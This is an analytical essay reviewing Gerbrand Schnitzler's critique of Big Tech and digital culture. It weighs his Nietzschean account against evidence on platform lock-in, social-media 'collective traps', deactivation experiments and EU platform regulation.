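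His example from education has held up better, at least for Microsoft. He writes that companies such as Microsoft and Facebook were entering classrooms by giving away technology for remote teaching. In spring 2020, Microsoft reported that more than 180,000 educational institutions were using Teams, its program for online meetings and lessons. Facebook never became an important supplier of school software, but Google, which he does not mention in this passage, did. Google Classroom grew from 40 million to 150 million users in about a year.

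According to the Dutch economics journal ESB, users become locked in when switching to another platform is costly or difficult, which leaves room for only a few successful platforms. A school that has put its lessons, homework and pupils' accounts into Teams faces this problem even if the software is free. Schools can still bargain if they act together. In 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned them to stop using Google's education software unless the company dealt with serious privacy risks, and Google agreed to changes that the schools' joint organisations had negotiated.

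Schnitzler connects these examples through Naomi Klein's phrase "Screen New Deal". In an essay for The Intercept in May 2020, Klein argued that technology companies were using the emergency to win public money for plans they already had, in which homes would permanently double as schools, offices and doctors' surgeries. Schnitzler feared a "no touch" future. Cuomo had encouraged such fears by asking why the state still needed all its physical classrooms. But in September 2021 New York City reopened its schools without a remote option. Telemedicine also declined, although it remained more common than before the pandemic. Many office workers still work from home for part of the week, mostly because they like it.

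The Dutch contact-tracing app is a stronger example than any of these. Schnitzler mocks officials who hurriedly held an "appathon", as the Dutch health ministry did in April 2020 to find such an app. None of the seven candidates was good enough, so the ministry built its own, CoronaMelder, on a system that Apple and Google had designed. The two companies let governments use this system only if contact data stayed on people's phones. Britain wanted a central database and built an app without the system, but the app worked badly on iPhones and the government abandoned it. In April 2021 the Dutch health minister had to stop CoronaMelder's warnings for two days because of a privacy leak in Google's part of the software. The Rathenau Instituut observed that year that the government had made itself dependent on private developers whose responsibilities were unclear.

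In this case the companies probably protected privacy better than some governments would have. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of unchecked power, and Hans de Zwart's *Freedom From Domination and Our Technological Predicament* applies this view to Google and Facebook. By that standard, the companies' power was still a problem even if they used it well, because two companies could decide what kind of app an elected government could offer.

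Musk has since combined influence over public debate with power inside government. Alemanno and Veraldi (2025) write in *Musk, Power, and the EU* that he put money into Trump's campaign, turned X into a weapon and then defined the new administration's first 100 days. He spent more than 250 million dollars on the 2024 election and led a drive to cut the federal government until he left in May 2025. Unlike a billionaire who only donates, he could also decide what millions of voters saw in their feeds, and he needed no one's permission to change it, though nobody knows how many votes X changed.

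## Why he thinks users accept it, and what he proposes

Schnitzler wrote *Wij nihilisten* to explain why so many people joined X and Facebook when nobody had to. It opens with his dispute with Piet Hein Coebergh, the lecturer he attacked on Twitter in 2019, who held a research post at Hogeschool Leiden, a university of applied sciences. Coebergh had said in his newspaper interview that life under Big Brother wasn't so bad, because it caused people no trouble. He considered the loss of privacy quite reasonable in return for what the internet offers, since on balance the internet makes people more happy than sad.

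Schnitzler replied with a tweet that ended "What. An. Idiot." It got 35 retweets and 64 likes, which he admits in *Wij nihilisten* gave him some satisfaction. His answer in the book is better and combines two objections.

One of Schnitzler's objections is that surveillance does cause trouble for minorities and people in deprived neighbourhoods, though Coebergh said that "we" have no trouble from it. A man in a prosperous street may get free maps and never notice the profiling, while a man in a poorer postcode may be refused a phone contract because his neighbours pay their bills late. A defender of Coebergh's reasoning could accept this and add the second man's loss to the total.

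Schnitzler thinks internet users have absorbed the utilitarian principle of the greatest happiness for the greatest number and look for that happiness in convenience, speed and efficiency. In return, they accept troll factories, the uncontrolled power of Big Tech and growing distrust between citizens. He objects to this trade, but the utilitarianism he describes is narrow. John Stuart Mill ranked some pleasures above others, and any careful utilitarian would count damage to democracy as a harm, so Schnitzler's objection works better against people who count only convenience. To show that convenience could never make up for a loss of judgment or freedom, he needs an account of what makes a life good, and he turns to Nietzsche for one.

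### Nietzsche's last man

For centuries Christianity gave Europeans a purpose in life and a reason to be good. When Nietzsche wrote that God was dead, he meant that Christian belief had lost its influence. In Schnitzler's retelling, the moral rules survived, but without an authority behind them they could no longer bind people together.

People cannot live with that emptiness for long. They could create their own values, but Nietzsche thought Christianity had dulled this ability and turned them into tame sheep. They become passive nihilists, who adopt new idols to make up for the loss. Schnitzler thinks the most popular idol is technology, because it promises that people can become gods themselves.

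The result is the "last man" of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*. He has his little pleasures by day and by night, looks after his health and avoids anything that might hurt. "We have discovered happiness," the last men say, and blink. Schnitzler sees the same priorities in people who value safety, health and ease above all else. They are inclined to techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve every problem. One of his examples is the ecomodernists, who want to tackle climate change with more nuclear power or more intensive farming. The example is unfair to anyone who supports nuclear power after comparing its emissions and risks with those of the alternatives.

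He gave VU Magazine a more ordinary example. After two years of pandemic teaching, he expected his students at the Vrije Universiteit to be desperate to return to the lecture hall, but most preferred online lectures. When he asked what would happen if they missed meeting the love of their life on the way to the university, they hadn't considered it. A student who stays at home knows she saves an hour of travel but can't know whom she would have met. Still, a student with a long journey and a part-time job may have thought carefully about what she could miss and stayed at home anyway.

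The last man is a recognisable description of what many users value, but a less convincing explanation of why they took up smartphones. If the loss of religion were the main cause, strongly religious societies should have resisted, yet social media are at least as popular in the Gulf states as in the secular Netherlands. Schnitzler could answer that people can go on worshipping after their faith has stopped guiding their lives. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test.

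### Whose wishes?

Schnitzler asks how a small technological elite built, in barely fifteen years, an environment that feels to most people like a second skin. His provisional answer is that the elite's ambitions and dreams are essentially everyone's. He studies this elite through the figure of the "nerd", his term for the computer scientists, system builders and game developers who became the dominant cultural force. He told VU Magazine that other people largely share the nerd's wish for control, predictability and convenience, and the nerd's tendency to hand human abilities over to something else. The publisher's English summary, De Bezige Bij's *We Nihilists*, shortens this to "in fact, we are all nerds".

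Schnitzler concludes that society has a human problem, or a "cultural task", before it has a technological one. Zuboff instead blames a lack of regulation. In a New York Times essay, Zuboff (2020) describes a 1997 debate on privacy in which technology executives told American officials that the industry could regulate itself, while civil libertarians warned of an unprecedented threat to freedom. A commissioner asked where to draw the line, and Zuboff writes that nobody ever drew it. She also called for stronger regulation at the end of a lecture on the same subject, according to *Packaging and scholarship* (2020), a summary by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research.

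The two explanations partly concern different things. People plainly wanted search engines, maps and a way to message their friends, but that does not mean they wanted companies to keep the data and sell predictions from it. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking iPhone users across other companies' apps and websites, and most users who were asked refused. Schnitzler's claim that everyone shares the elite's wishes therefore fits the products much better than the business model.

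### Staying because others stay

Users may not even want the product, since they may be on a platform mainly because everyone else is. Suppose a student would be happiest if TikTok did not exist. Compared with that, using it along with everyone else leaves her 10 dollars worse off, and being the only one without it leaves her 60 dollars worse off. She would have to be paid the 50-dollar difference to quit alone, but she would pay 10 dollars to have everyone quit. An economist who asked only what she would need to quit alone would conclude that TikTok was worth 50 dollars to her.

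In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for people in this position among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked the same question, but told users to assume that all participating students at the university had been asked to leave too. Finally, users chose whether to deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including their own, and said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for this.

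| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if the others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users worse off because the platform exists | 60% | 46% |

Users most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. When the researchers asked about navigation apps, users did not want everyone to stop using them, so the results do not simply reflect a dislike of phones or technology companies.

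The percentages probably do not apply to students in general. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who declined the Instagram study were less likely to want a world without Instagram. The mass deactivation never took place, because it required two thirds of the students at a university to sign up, so participants were putting a price on something they had not experienced.

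These results weaken Coebergh's defence most, because his own method of adding up what TikTok is worth to people gives a negative total for these students. Schnitzler can make that point without relying on Nietzsche. But the study also weakens Schnitzler's inference from use to desire, since many of the students used an app they would have liked to see disappear.

Part of his explanation still holds. Students wanted 39 dollars to give up TikTok even when the other students were supposed to be leaving too, so many of them presumably got something from the app itself. Fear of missing out also resembles the wish to be seen, which Schnitzler mentioned to VU Magazine, remarking that "we really want those likes". But a student who feels trapped on the app because her friends use it may already know what she values, and more reflection on her part will not get them to leave.

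Companies can also make the trap worse. When an iPhone user texts someone with another brand of phone, her messages appear on her screen in green bubbles instead of blue ones, and some American teenagers consider green bubbles socially embarrassing. This can increase iPhone sales without any improvement to the phone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) argue in a later policy summary, *Product market traps in social media*, for regulating features that make life harder for people who don't use a product.

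### A week without a phone

Schnitzler's own evidence comes from his teaching at the Bildung Academie. He told Montessori Magazine (2022) that after a long period of solitary writing he was drawn to teaching again, and the Academie then asked him to join. In its module on digitalisation, students gave up their smartphones and social media for a week, then discussed the experience. By August 2017, five cohorts totalling just over a hundred students had done this, and he had interviewed fifteen of the students in depth.

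In *Kleine filosofie van de digitale onthouding*, Schnitzler argues that people understand things by contrast, and that constant phone use has made the digital world hard to distinguish from the rest of life. He thinks a week away from it restores the contrast, and he did not want participants to abstain permanently.

In the interviews, the word "real" came up most often, usually as "more real". Students used it about their bedrooms, public places and above all conversations, which seemed deeper. Anne, a first-year student of public administration, went to a concert and at first worried about how she would share it, but then she was relieved and felt that she was simply there. Another student, Stijn Out, read a draft of the book and within an hour had removed Instagram, Snapchat and his e-mail app from his phone.

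Schnitzler writes that the students' stories are everyone's stories, but the interviews can't support so broad a claim. The students had chosen a school devoted to self-development, and they described the week to the teacher who had assigned it. There was no comparison group, and a week of hiking might also have made conversations feel deeper. The interviews are useful for their intended purpose of describing how it feels to be without a phone.

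Randomised experiments give a better idea of the size of the benefit. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to leave for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left gained about an hour a day and were slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, but knew less about the news. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended. Before the 2020 election, Allcott and a larger team (2025) paid some 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to leave, just over a quarter of them for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. Compared with the one-week group, the six-week group improved in emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a person in the middle of a group of 100 up about two places.

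Blocking the internet on phones seems to do more. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to do this for two weeks, while they could still call, text and use a computer. Their attention, mental health and sense of well-being improved, and they spent more time with other people in person, which resembles what Schnitzler's students described. Only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The researchers also reported that 91 per cent improved on at least one of the three measures, but about 88 per cent would have done so if each score had gone up or down at random, independently of the others.

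Overall, the evidence is mixed. In a 2025 review, Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten studies of people who temporarily gave up social media and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. A break probably helps some people a little and rarely does much harm.

These experiments also make Schnitzler's exercise more relevant to the collective trap. In the 2020 study, the typical user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. Yet people who gave it up were, if anything, a little happier, even though their friends had stayed on it. They may have overestimated how much they would miss. A week offline can correct that mistake, at least for people who find they can still see their friends.

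### What he would have people do

Schnitzler's main advice is to decide what matters before deciding which technology to use. He told VU Magazine that people should ask what they find important and how they can become wiser, draw up a "register of values" from the answers, and let it guide them on subjects such as technology and climate. For example, a father who puts attention to his children first might leave his phone in the hall during dinner but keep the app he uses to video-call a daughter abroad. Schnitzler does not tell everyone to give up their smartphone, because this approach leads different people to different choices.

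Schnitzler said that if he had a smartphone, he would need strict rules to avoid watching cat films all day. He admitted that he visits Twitter, and added that he sees "that" as a form of resistance. It is not quite clear whether he means doing without the phone or arguing on Twitter.

His most original proposal is the social work placement. He would have people from the Zuidas, Amsterdam's district of banks and law firms, spend some time working in debt relief, so that they have to ask what a humane existence is. This fits his first reply to Coebergh better than a detox does, because a banker who helps a family with its debts may learn how a risk score can affect someone else's life, while a week offline teaches a person about her own. There seems to be no research on whether such placements would change how people design or use technology.

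An obvious complaint is that this makes individuals responsible for a problem that companies created. Critics made a similar complaint about the oil company BP, which helped to popularise the personal "carbon footprint" in the 2000s. They accused it of diverting attention from oil producers to motorists. Schnitzler himself compares the digital world to the climate crisis, writing that both raise the question of what people themselves contribute.

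He replies that he wants to add to the criticism of the system, not replace it. He writes that critics are right to attack the companies that hoard data, that they still need to do so, and that engineers should make ethics central to design. But he thinks these critics have been too timid in criticizing the culture in which the products succeed. Marleen Stikker, the internet pioneer who leads Waag, had argued that the internet is broken but "we" can repair it. Schnitzler wants to know more about that "we", since users are a product of the system and also keep it going.

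This shows that he doesn't excuse the companies, but not that his remedies are strong enough. Many people could each realise that they value real conversation and still need WhatsApp because their football club announces its matches nowhere else.

He also thinks the damage to society calls for more than stricter legislation. He doesn't say which laws he would like to see in either the introduction to *Wij nihilisten* or the VU Magazine interview, although his newspaper columns may be more specific. *Empathy in times of digitisation* (Schnitzler, 2022), a column for legal readers, opens with a sharp rise in Dutch court cases over sedition, threats and public assaults. He connects this rise to an "almost unbridgeable empathy gap" that online life creates, so even when writing for legal readers he begins with a cultural explanation.

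### European law and leaving together

European law has become much stricter since Schnitzler's first book. In 2000 the EU largely exempted platforms from liability for what users posted. *Het temmen van Trump tech* (2024) traces the later change in policy to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has required companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling and bans profiling-based advertising to minors. *Big tech's threat to European speech* (2025) describes the stricter rules for political advertising that followed on 10 October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120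 million euros under the Digital Services Act, but a month earlier it had proposed loosening parts of the data protection rules.

The law requires platforms to tell users when they hide or demote their posts, but DeGoedeZaak's *BURGERINITIATIEF*, a Dutch citizens' initiative from 2026, says the Netherlands hardly enforces this. The eight organisations behind it had collected 32,522 of the 40,000 signatures they need to put the matter before parliament. Schnitzler is right that law has limits even when authorities enforce it. A feed without profiling helps only the people who choose it, and a right to refuse tracking does nothing for a student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there.

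Some campaigners are trying to get people to leave together. On 17 November 2026 a new Dutch foundation, The Big Swing, called on politicians and journalists to move from X to Bluesky and related services, which let users keep one identity across several platforms. Its founder, Nanko Borsboom, hopes other users will follow them, according to The Firewall's *The Big Swing wil Big Tech raken ‘waar het pijn doet’* (5 December 2026). Borsboom is also a donor to The Firewall. The campaign is not Schnitzler's, and he was not among the announced speakers at the launch, though Stikker was.

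The Big Swing addresses the collective trap more directly than Schnitzler's remedies do, because it starts with the people others go to X to read. But each politician still has a reason to wait, since whoever leaves first loses an audience to rivals who stay.
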